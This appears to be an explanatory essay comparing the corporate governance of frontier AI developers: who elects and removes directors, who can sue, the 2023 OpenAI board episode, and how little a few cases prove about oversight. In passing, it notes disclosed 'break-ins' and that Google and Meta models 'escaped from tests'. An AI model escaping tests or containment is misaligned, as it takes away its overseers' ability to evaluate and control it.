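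Stockholders of Meta and Alphabet have had some success suing over how the companies were run. Meta's directors and officers agreed to pay $190 million to settle a suit over years of privacy failures, and Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance to settle a suit over its antitrust problems. Both suits were about breaking the law, where directors have the least protection.

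The founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

### The structures compared

| Developer | Who elects directors | Who can remove them | Who can sue | Who has used the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation | Attorneys general, over the charity; holders of 2% of the stock, over the balance of interests | The old board fired Altman in 2023 and lost; the attorneys general changed the 2025 restructuring |
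| Anthropic | The trust, four; the general vote, three | The trust, for its four; normally the general vote, for the rest | Holders of $2 million of stock, over the balance of interests | The trust has appointed directors but has not publicly removed any |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, through his votes | Musk | SpaceX's stockholders | xAI's owners dropped its benefit status |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Zuckerberg | Stockholders | Stockholders, in the privacy suit |
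| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin | Stockholders | Stockholders, in the antitrust suit |

The attorneys general are the only ones in the table who made a developer give up something large that its investors wanted and who kept what they had won. They had legal power over the company, owned no shares in it, and didn't have to worry that its engineers would quit. But they had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity, which no other developer in the table did.

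### How much a few cases can prove

Only one board has tried to remove a frontier developer's chief executive, in 2023, and it failed. That failure makes it hard to believe that such boards nearly always win, but one case is too few to tell whether they would win 10% or 60% of the time. Even if they won half of such fights, they would have a 50% chance of losing the first and a one-in-eight chance of losing the first three.

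The developers also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. OpenAI disclosed more break-ins than Anthropic, but the cause could be its structure, its testing methods, how it rewards models in training, or how thoroughly it searched its records. Google and Meta, which have quite different structures, also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests.

Defenders of these structures can reply that a power may influence decisions even if no one uses it. If executives expect a safety committee to block most reckless releases, they will rarely propose them, so the committee may block nothing for years. Anthropic's trustees may matter mainly because Amodei knows they elect most of his board. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 may be partly due to a safety committee that could have insisted on them.

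A committee that nobody feared would have the same record. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how often directors asked for changes, what information they had at the time, and whether executives altered their plans. A developer could publish the number of times its safety committee required a change without revealing secrets. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI could ask for more, including whether the two employees' emails ever reached Kolter.
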